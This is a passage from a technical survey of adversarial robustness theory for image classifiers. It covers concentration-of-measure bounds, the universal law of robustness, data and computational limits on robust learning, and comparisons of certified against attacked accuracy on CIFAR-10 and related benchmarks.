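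Assuming smoothness (a small L) also implicitly assumes that pixels are not strongly correlated. If all 3,072 values of an image were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.25, L would be 0.25, and a classifier with a 1% error rate would have half of its inputs within 0.58 of an error. But real pixels tend to brighten and darken together. A shared brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel gives the images a standard deviation of 0.1·√3072 ≈ 5.5 in one direction, so L is at least 5.5. The bound on the distance to an error then rises from 0.58 to at least 12.9, which is too large to matter in practice.

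The same theorem explains why one adversarial change can fool several models. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of inputs, and no class is too common, the probability that some change of size η fools both is at least the bound for one classifier minus 2δ. With η = 2L and 2% disagreement, this probability is at least 79%. Fawzi and colleagues also cover generators that only approximate the true distribution, by adding the Wasserstein distance between the generated and true distributions to their bound on the average robust radius.

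*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) replaces the generator with a condition on density. Each class has a distribution on the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ whose density never exceeds some number U. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to a class, then the probability that an input from that class is already misclassified, or changes its prediction within an ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

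1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues take this version from the proof to correct an error in the published statement. If U = 10, as when a class is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, the probability at ε = 1 is at least 93% in any dimension. A change of size 1 is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

The result is much weaker for ℓ∞. Suppose the data is spread evenly over the cube and a classifier checks only whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. A change of 8/255 alters its prediction for only 6.3% of inputs, however many other pixels there are. So no theorem that covers every classifier can guarantee that a change of this size alters the prediction for more than 6.3% of inputs, even when the data is uniform. Shafahi and colleagues note that ℓ∞ guarantees are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube.

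| Result | Assumption about the data | What counts as an adversarial example | Applies to a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on high-dimensional spheres | An error judged by the true label of x′ | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | An error judged by the true label of x′ | No |
| Dohmatob | A transportation-cost inequality | Any answer other than the label of x | No |
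| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of Gaussian numbers | A changed prediction | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on the unit cube | A changed prediction | Yes |

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

To measure how concentrated a dataset is, researchers look for a set with a given probability, say 1%, whose probability grows as little as possible when the set is enlarged by ε. If they find one that grows only to 3%, concentration alone cannot rule out a classifier with a 1% error rate and 97% robust accuracy, because the classifier could in principle make all its errors in that set.

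A simple candidate for the error region is the brightest 1% of images. Suppose average brightness has a Gaussian distribution across images with a standard deviation of 0.1. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can raise average brightness by at most 0.031, or 0.31 standard deviations, so only 2.2% of images are in the region or can be moved into it.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite several studies that estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including work by Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) and by Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021). Prescott, Zhang and Evans searched among half-spaces, like the one in the brightness example, and found sets that grow more slowly than those from 2019. They concluded that the concentration of these datasets does not explain why leading classifiers are so vulnerable.

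The density bound has a different weakness, because U can be enormous. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, equivalent to changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, the bound is vacuous once U exceeds about 146,000. If a class's images left just 1% of each value's range unused, they would occupy at most 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and U would exceed 10¹³.

According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension, at a rate that depends on the size of the perturbation. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier does exist. Pal and colleagues call such distributions "concentrated", although these distributions violate the assumptions of the theorems based on concentration of measure. Malekzadeh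 Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localized".

They tested for localization in photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and images from ten AI generators. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average λ for the seed images was 0.80, which corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96 pixels, it was 2.91. λ also increased with resolution in the other two datasets.

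With λ = 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative unless the typical change to each pixel is at least about half of the range from black to white. The attacks tested by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed typical changes of only 0.1% to 1% of that range.

The box volumes are rough estimates. Each class of seeds had only 300 original images, so the team made about 100 altered copies of each image to get enough data. The true classes probably include much more variation. However, the 1% example shows that even slight localization makes the density bound useless, so this conclusion does not depend on the exact volumes. It is harder to establish whether the classes are also separated enough for robustness, and the boxes do not measure this.

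### Higher resolution

Dimension can still matter when these assumptions fail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same three datasets, with images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used four architectures, each with ordinary training and three defences. For every network, they measured the mean squared change per value needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, this change fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated images as the resolution rose from 64 to 400.

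The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust network on the food photographs at every resolution. The last column is the total ℓ2 length, calculated from the mean squared change.

| Pixels per side | Values per image | Typical change per value | Total ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
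| 400 | 480,000 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

The change becomes smaller at each pixel, which makes it harder to see, but its total length grows. Under the density theorem, with U fixed, the total length would stay the same and the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. The networks therefore became more vulnerable per pixel, but more slowly than the theorem predicts.

The geometry does not force even this increase. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the resulting 64-pixel image to the smaller network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this combination would be at least as robust per pixel as the smaller network. But it would lose the fine detail, and networks trained at low resolution were typically less accurate on unaltered images. This suggests that the larger networks gain accuracy from fine detail that an adversary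 can easily alter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from geometry and the data or from the networks' architecture.

They also prove that forcing a particular wrong answer takes only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong answer. On the unit cube, if a class occupies at least a share V of the volume, reaching it takes at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) more ℓ2 distance than in the basic concentration argument. For V = 10%, this bound is about 0.86 in any dimension. The proof assumes the same bounded densities, which real images lack, but in their experiments the extra mean squared change for a chosen target shrank as resolution rose.

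### Vulnerability in random networks

Isoperimetry can also apply to a network's weights instead of its data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)* (Daniely, 2025) studies networks with random, untrained weights. The theorem holds for any fixed input of n positions with d numbers each, so it requires no assumption about the data distribution.

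The simplest version uses activation functions that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x). Negating the input then negates the output, so among all rotated versions of an input, at least half have an output ≥ 0 and at least half have an output ≤ 0. Rotations in high dimensions form a concentrated space, so most rotated versions lie close to one whose output has the opposite sign. Since random weights have the same distribution after a rotation, the original input behaves like a randomly rotated one. So with high probability, a change of about 1/√d of the input's length is enough to flip the output's sign.

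For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, the theorem's constants imply that an adversarial change of at most 12% of the input's length exists with 50% probability, and one of at most 23% with 99% probability. Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU networks of any constant depth, with an extra logarithmic factor. The proof does not show how to find the change, although earlier papers showed that gradient descent finds one in random fully connected networks.

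The bound means little for the usual convolutional network for colour images, because d is the number of values at each position, and a colour pixel has only three. If the first layer takes separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels as input, d is 768 and the bound becomes meaningful. The theorem shows that small adversarial changes can exist before a network is trained. Training changes the weights, so it might remove this vulnerability or add to it.

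Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, describes how the vulnerable share of the data grows as the budget rises for a single model. Under regularity conditions, a small increase t in the budget makes an additional share of roughly t^γ vulnerable, where

γ = (m − k)/β.

Here m is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, k is the dimension of the set where the new vulnerability starts, and β describes how quickly the robust radius increases with distance from that set. Along an ordinary decision boundary, k = m − 1 and β = 1, so doubling a small increase in the budget doubles the newly vulnerable share. If the vulnerability starts at a single point on a two-dimensional surface and β is still 1, the region grows like a disc, and doubling the increase quadruples the share. Robust accuracy at one budget is not enough to determine which pattern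 applies. The constants in this law depend on the trained model, so it does not limit what other classifiers could achieve.

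## Limits set by finite data, model size and computation

The theorems in the last two sections bound how robust any classifier can be. Even when a robust classifier exists, a training algorithm still has to find it from finitely many examples, with a model of limited size and in reasonable time.

### Learning from few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common classes in d dimensions. An input with label y = ±1 equals yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner does not know the vector θ. This vector has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The standard deviation σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4).

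A simple learner multiplies each of n training inputs by its label and averages the results. The average w equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate, and the learner classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. On ordinary inputs the errors in w mostly cancel, so a single training example is enough for high accuracy.

An ℓ∞ adversary makes the same errors add up, because it can lower the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. When noise dominates w, this norm is about 0.8σd/√n. The useful part of the score, w·θ, is about d, so it exceeds the adversary's reduction only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. The table gives typical values for d = 3,072, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, when every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1.

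| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 1% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 93% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can avoid this growth. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust accuracy of any method is at most about 50%, regardless of what kind of classifier it produces or how long it runs.

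In the proof, the coordinates of θ come from a standard Gaussian distribution. Given the training examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z. As far as the learner can know, new inputs from one class scatter around z and those from the other around −z, with the same spread. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from inputs in the first class and add it to inputs in the second. Both classes then have the same distribution, so nobody who knows only the training examples can tell them apart. The coordinates of z have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), so z is small when there are few examples.

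The theorem describes how the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with d, but its constants make the bound weak at the size of a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). With σ = 5 and one example, the largest coordinate of z is typically about 0.7, so the argument gives almost no limit for perturbation budgets well below 0.7. If ε = 0.25 and σ grows as above, d would have to reach about 700,000 before the proof ruled out robust learning from even a single example.

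The √d factor also depends on the data distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, inputs consist of 1s and −1s, each matching a hidden class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images a network needed to be robust, but it made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

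In experiments on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than accuracy under attack did. Existing training methods evidently need more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, although these experiments don't prove that every method would.

The extra data need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into errors on the original inputs and changes of prediction within the perturbation set. A learner can measure these changes without labels. For Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, enough unlabelled inputs make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. This fits the large gains from artificial images reported earlier for both adversarial and certified training.

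However, more data may not quickly close the gap in ordinary accuracy between robustly and normally trained classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in both of these models, extra examples can at first widen this gap.

### Learners that must leave the class

Schmidt and colleagues' results concern particular distributions. Other results in learning theory describe which classes of classifiers can be learned under any distribution. For ordinary learning, this depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. A learner can get arbitrarily close to the accuracy of the best member of the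 class from a finite number of examples if and only if the VC dimension is finite. It can do so by picking the member that makes the fewest errors on a large enough sample.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this simple rule can fail for robust learning. In an example with 30 points whose perturbation sets do not overlap, each classifier in the class labels every input "yes" except ten isolated inputs, its flaws, which lie in the perturbation sets of ten different points. No two classifiers share a flaw, and the VC dimension of the class is at most 1.

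Suppose the data come only from the 20 points where one particular classifier has no flaws, and the learner sees ten of them. A proper learner must output a member of the class, so it has to accept ten flaws. It can avoid flaws at the ten points it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the 20 points it has not seen occur in the data. On average, about five of its flaws fall among the 20 data points, so its robust accuracy is about 75%.

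More examples would solve this case, but the class in the proof contains families of this kind of every size, so no fixed number of examples is enough. A classifier that always answers "yes" is perfectly robust on these data, but it doesn't belong to the class.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that an improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class it is learning, can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension under any choice of perturbation sets. Their learner trains many members of the class, each robust on a small subset of the examples, and concentrates on altered inputs that earlier members misclassified. A majority vote of these members correctly classifies every permitted alteration of every training example. The vote's robust accuracy carries over to new data because a small number of examples determines the whole vote.

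The number of examples in this guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For linear classifiers, it grows roughly with the square of the VC dimension, which is about 9.4 million for 3,072 inputs, before constant factors. The number proven necessary is much smaller, so the true requirement is unknown. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) narrows the gap in a special case. It shows that the requirement is roughly proportional to the VC dimension if a suitable attack always finds an adversarial example with few queries and some member of the class is perfectly robust.

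Adversarial training is a proper learning method, since it searches among the parameter settings of one network. But the hypothesis class in the proof is artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary network architectures have the same defect.

### The universal law of robustness

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels between −1 and 1 more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 satisfies

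L ≳ √(nd/p),

where ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Inputs have a typical length of about 1. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the hidden factors, a model with 1.5 million parameters must have a constant near 10, and getting down to 1 takes about 150 million parameters.

The proof begins with a single function f, chosen before seeing the data, whose Lipschitz constant is L. By isoperimetry, f is close to its average value on almost all inputs. To fit random labels, f must be near 1 on about half of the inputs and near −1 on the rest, and at least one of these values is far from the average. The chance of fitting one such label is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions.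 At least one of these functions is likely to fit all the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which is equivalent to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly as strong as possible. A model can fit the labels with a smooth bump at each training input, whose height equals the input's label. This takes n(d + 1) parameters to store the n inputs and labels, and the model's Lipschitz constant is of order 1. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first saves parameters but makes the bumps steeper. For example, reducing 3,072 dimensions to 30 lets 50,000 bumps fit in about 1.5 million parameters, but it brings the inputs closer together by a factor of about √(3072/30) ≈ 10, so the bumps must be ten times as steep.

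The law rests on several assumptions:

- The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs do not determine, and the model fits part of that noise. Stopping training at the noise level avoids the conclusion.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them has a limited effect on the output. Otherwise a single parameter could encode a whole catalogue of functions in its digits.
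- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, whose dimension is large enough.

The law grew out of a conjecture for two-layer networks with weights of any size, which Bubeck and Sellke did not settle. According to Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Shmalo (2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*.

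The hidden constants matter a great deal at realistic sizes. Peter gives an explicit version in which √(nd/p) is divided by at least 512. For a model with 1.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.02. But any function that assigns 1 to one input of length 1 and −1 to another must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the two inputs are at most 2 apart. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but the law as proved does not improve on this simpler bound for CIFAR-10.

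In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data. They replace d by an "effective dimension", since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST they guess 15 to 150, which gives a requirement of 1 million to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

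The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on the dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assume a dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, but they also cite a measurement of about 40. With 40, nd is about 560 million, and LipNeXt already has more parameters than that. For CIFAR-10, the brightness example in the previous section suggests a similarly small dimension. Images with a length of about 28 that vary by 5.5 in one direction are no more concentrated than Gaussian data in about 25 dimensions. The law would then require only about 1.3 million parameters. Separate evidence from the fitted scaling law for adversarial training described earlier suggests that the limit was too little computation rather than too few parameters.

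### From a large constant to a small radius

A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that a classifier is vulnerable, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the data. The points (3, 2) and (−1, −1) from the first example are 5 apart. A score could be 1 near the first point and −1 near the second, changing linearly between these values over a distance of 0.02 halfway between the points. Its Lipschitz constant would be 100, but its robust radius at both points would be about 2.49, almost the limit for any classifier. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the labels with an exponentially small average squared slope.

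The law does limit the Lipschitz certificate described earlier, because a larger L means a smaller certified radius even if the true radius is large.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling the scores cannot change. They consider a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which plays the role of the number of parameters. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any member of the class has on new data, then under mild conditions its average distance to the boundary is at most about

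√(p/(nd)),

again up to constants, when d is large. This is a genuine upper bound on robustness, but it still leaves room for useful classifiers. For p = 1.5 million on CIFAR-10 it is 0.1 times the typical length of an input, or about 2.8 in ordinary pixel units, well above the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can reach. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance did increase with the width of the network.

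Other extensions keep the Lipschitz constant and relax different assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) had already dropped isoperimetry. According to Peter, its result holds for any distribution on a bounded region but loses the factor √d. Peter's four theorems keep that factor.

| Extension | Assumption it relaxes | Resulting limit, ignoring constants | Price |
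|---|---|---|---|
| von Berg and colleagues | A smooth score | Average distance ≤ √(p/(nd)) | A finite class; other classes need a measure based on score margins |
| Wu and colleagues | Isoperimetry | L ≥ √(n/p) | No factor √d |
| Peter, log-concave data | Gaussian-type concentration | L ≥ √(nd/p), less a logarithmic factor in general | A cap on parameters per example |
| Peter, mixtures | Equal concentration in every component | L ≥ √(nd/p), using average concentration | Enough examples to represent the mixture |
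| Peter, K outputs | A single output | L ≥ √(nd/(pK)) | The factor √K, unless the noise is independent of the input |
| Peter, dependent data | Independent examples | L ≥ √(nd/p) | More examples when dependence is strong |

Log-concave distributions include some with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as the exponential distribution. Peter's theorem for them allows at most about 16 parameters per training example, or 790,000 for CIFAR-10, so it does not cover models large enough to have a constant near 1. Peter proves that some cap is necessary, but it may not have to be this one. The theorem on dependent data assumes that the inputs form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the past only through the one before it.

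Meeting the law's parameter count does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only their last layer. By the measure in that work, these models are non-robust however large they are.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A learner with enough data and a large enough model may still need too much time. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* summarises two results by Bubeck and colleagues, from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). The first is that, with unlimited time, robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning, up to polynomial factors such as √d, whenever a robust classifier exists. The second is that, for at least one task, a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier, but finding it takes exponentially many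 statistical queries. A statistical query is a request for an average over the data, such as an average gradient, rather than for individual examples.

A simpler task, built from the parity functions described earlier, shows how this can happen. Each input starts with 100 random bits, each written three times. The label indicates whether a secret subset of the 100 bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The input ends with one more bit that equals the label. The adversary may flip any one of the 301 bits.

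Ordinary learning is trivial because the last bit gives the answer. There is also a perfectly robust classifier, which ignores the last bit, takes a majority vote in each group of three and computes the parity of the secret subset. Since the adversary can always flip the last bit, every robust classifier must compute the parity from the other bits.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 110 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one. Averages hardly help to find it, because the parity of any wrong subset agrees with the label on exactly half of all inputs. This is true even if the subset is wrong by a single bit, so a learner gets no sign that it is close.

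A task that is hard for statistical-query algorithms can be easy for others. Here, a learner that looks at individual examples can treat them as linear equations and quickly solve for the subset. This method fails if someone flips 10% of the labels at random before copying each label into its example's last bit. Nobody knows an efficient alternative, and some cryptography relies on there being none. With the flipped labels, a robust classifier can be 90% accurate, while one that reads the last bit is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs.

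Bubeck and colleagues' follow-up work uses a cryptographic assumption in a similar way. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes a task in which an efficient classifier can withstand a constant number of flipped bits, but no efficient learner can find any robust classifier better than a trivial one. Such tasks have a secret built into them, and there is no proof that photographs do. The difficulty in these tasks is learning the classifier from data, which is different from the difficulty of verifying a trained network.

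### Efficient robust learning

Efficient robust learning is possible for some distributions. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and compares the learned classifier with classifiers that have few inputs near their boundaries. For every r, the probability that an input lies within ℓ2 distance r of the boundary must be at most Kr, where K is about 0.8 for a linear classifier. The paper's algorithm learns a classifier whose error rate exceeds that of the best classifier meeting this condition by at most ν. The share of inputs within r of the learned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr.

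An older method, polynomial regression, is equally accurate but may return a classifier with a boundary near almost every input. Lange and colleagues prevent this by giving the polynomial Q(x, a) an extra input a. They require Q to increase with a at least as fast as it changes in any direction of x. It follows that

Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r)

for every x′ within r of x. The label of x′ depends on whether Q(x′, 0) exceeds a threshold. If the two outer values are 0.3 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6, every input within r of x gets the same label. The algorithm keeps the average gap between the outer values small, so few inputs have a threshold inside their gap. In practice it allows tiny violations of the requirement and smooths the polynomial to limit their effect. Lange and colleagues report that a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the use of an extra input.

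When Kr is no larger than about ν, the running time is roughly d^(K²/ν²). This is polynomial in d for fixed K and ν, and it nearly matches what statistical-query methods need for accuracy alone, so requiring robustness adds little computation. But the running time is impractical, at about 10³⁴⁹ steps for d = 3,072, K = 1 and ν = 0.1.

The Gaussian assumption also matters. Lange and colleagues note that without any assumption about the data, learning this class can require exponentially many examples. They describe another 2026 method that works for any distribution but starts from a classifier claimed to be robust. The method either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one that is robust at a radius smaller by a factor of √d. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors.

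Such repairs matter because testing may fail. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, which allows a tiny change to the input to change the classifier's answer. Without detecting the backdoor, a user can label fresh Gaussian inputs with the suspect classifier and train a replacement on them with Lange and colleagues' algorithm. The replacement has the same guarantee about its boundary whether or not the original was robust, but it preserves the original's answers only if the original was close to a robust classifier.

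## The gap between certified and attacked robustness

On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy under attack is far above the highest certified accuracy, but the two figures come from different models. A single model's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and a better attack or verifier can narrow that gap without any change to the model. Part of the gap between the two models' figures, however, is a real difference in robustness, which no verifier can remove.

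### Splitting the gap on RobustBench

RobustBench lists both kinds of model for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The leading model has an attacked accuracy of 73.71%. In 92nd place out of 99 is a five-layer network from 2020, trained with the interval-based method CROWN-IBP. It has an attacked accuracy of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%. The difference between 73.71% and 32.24% splits into

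73.71 − 32.24 = (73.71 − 32.64) + (32.64 − 32.24) = 41.07 + 0.40.

Only 0.4 points of the gap lie between the 2020 network's certified and attacked accuracies, so even a perfect verifier could not raise its certified accuracy above 32.64%. The other 41.1 points are the difference between the two networks' attacked accuracies. They measure a difference in robustness only if AutoAttack's figure for the leading model is about right, since RobustBench lists no certified accuracy for that model.

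Much of the 41.1-point gap comes from accuracy on unaltered images. The 2020 network classifies only 44.73% of these correctly, so it would trail the leader by 29 points even if no attack changed its answers. Attacks leave 73% of its correct answers unchanged, compared with 79% of the leader's.

The two networks also differ in size, data and computation. For example, the leader was trained on 300 million artificial images. De Palma offers a fairer comparison between two networks that share the CNN-7 architecture and the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images. One was trained adversarially, and the other is CC-Dist, the certified network that learns from it. Adding these two networks as intermediate steps divides the gap for a recent certified model into smaller parts.

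| Step | From | To | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the RobustBench leader to an adversarially trained CNN-7 | 73.71% attacked | 41.62% attacked | 32.09 |
| From adversarial to certified training | 41.62% attacked | 36.40% attacked | 5.22 |
| From attack to proof | 36.40% attacked | 35.05% certified | 1.35 |
| Total | 73.71% attacked | 35.05% certified | 38.66 |

With the architecture and images held fixed, training for provability lowers attacked accuracy by about five points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because De Palma used a different optimiser and a longer schedule for the certified network. The 32 points in the first row may also include an indirect loss from provability, since large networks are harder to certify. In the VNN-COMP results described earlier, widening CNN-7 lowered its certified accuracy.

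In the earlier comparison, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at this radius, 40.39%. Using this figure reduces the total gap to 33.3 points, but dividing that gap into its parts would also require SortNet's attacked accuracy. SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than CC-Dist's attacked accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could not raise CC-Dist's certified accuracy to SortNet's. SortNet's certified accuracy, the best among networks trained without extra data, is also only 1.2 points below the attacked accuracy of the small, adversarially trained CNN-7.

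### Comparisons across norms

The gap can seem to disappear when certified and attacked accuracy are measured for different sets of image changes. The largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7%, eight points above the attacked accuracy of the RobustBench leader, but its certificates only cover changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 36/255, or 0.141. The leader is tested against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about twelve times LipNeXt's radius.

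Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general rule for converting certificates. For inputs with d values, a certificate of radius r in ℓp guarantees safety against an ℓq attacker only up to

min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) · r.

Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius multiplies it by the 1/√d described earlier, so on CIFAR-10 an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, less than a quarter of 36/255, because an adversary can leave the ℓ∞ ball by changing a single colour value by nine steps, which has an ℓ2 length of 9/255. Neither certificate implies the other, and a model can be robust under one norm without being robust under the other.

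The mismatch also appears within single papers. Dhar and colleagues present their network HyCAS as narrowing the gap between ℓ2 certificates and resistance to ℓ∞ attacks. Both properties are worth measuring, but the two scores bound different quantities, so the difference between them doesn't measure how loose the certificates are.

### Certified and attacked scores under the same threat model

In each row of the table below, the attack and the proof use the same norm and radius. The ℓ∞ figures come from De Palma, except those for the wide CNN-7, which come from Ladner and colleagues. The last row is LipsLev, a text classifier by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. For the wide CNN-7, the attacked column gives the share of images for which the verifier found no counterexample.

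| Model | Data | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.2 |
| IBP-R-Dist | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 80.96% | 68.98% | 61.74% | 7.2 |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 85.37% | 74.61% | 60.28% | 14.3 |
| Adversarially trained CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 72.1 |
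| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.4 |
| SABR | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.34% | 36.03% | 35.16% | 0.9 |
| Adversarially trained CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 41.6 |
| CC-Dist | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.7 |
| Adversarially trained CNN-7 | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% | 16.8 |
| CC-Dist | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.2 |
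| LipsLev | IMDB reviews | Two character edits | 74.57% | 59.77% | 5.90% | 53.9 |

Verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so long that their certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images, so their gaps are approximate. A subset this small can be misleading. On the reduced ImageNet, one CC-Dist network had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images, but the average over the whole test set was 14.12%.

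For networks with certified training, the gap on CIFAR-10 is wider at 2/255 than at 8/255. This is probably because the best networks at the smaller radius are trained more on adversarial examples and less on interval bounds, which makes them harder to verify. A model with a narrow gap can still perform poorly. SABR's gap at 8/255 is under one point, but nearly two-thirds of the test images are neither certified nor classified correctly under attack.

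The gap can also widen as models improve. At a perturbation size of 2/255, adding an adversarially trained teacher network to a training method raised ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points, attacked accuracy by 1.6 and certified accuracy by 0.9. The gap between attacked and certified accuracy therefore grew from 5.5 to 6.2 points.

### Ratios of attack radius to certified radius

Accuracy at a single budget can hide how loose a certificate is. Suppose that for every input, the certified radius is 0.15 and the closest error an attack finds is at distance 0.5. Certified and attacked accuracy agree at a budget of 0.1, but are as far apart as possible at 0.3. The ratio of the two radii, here 3.3, doesn't depend on the budget.

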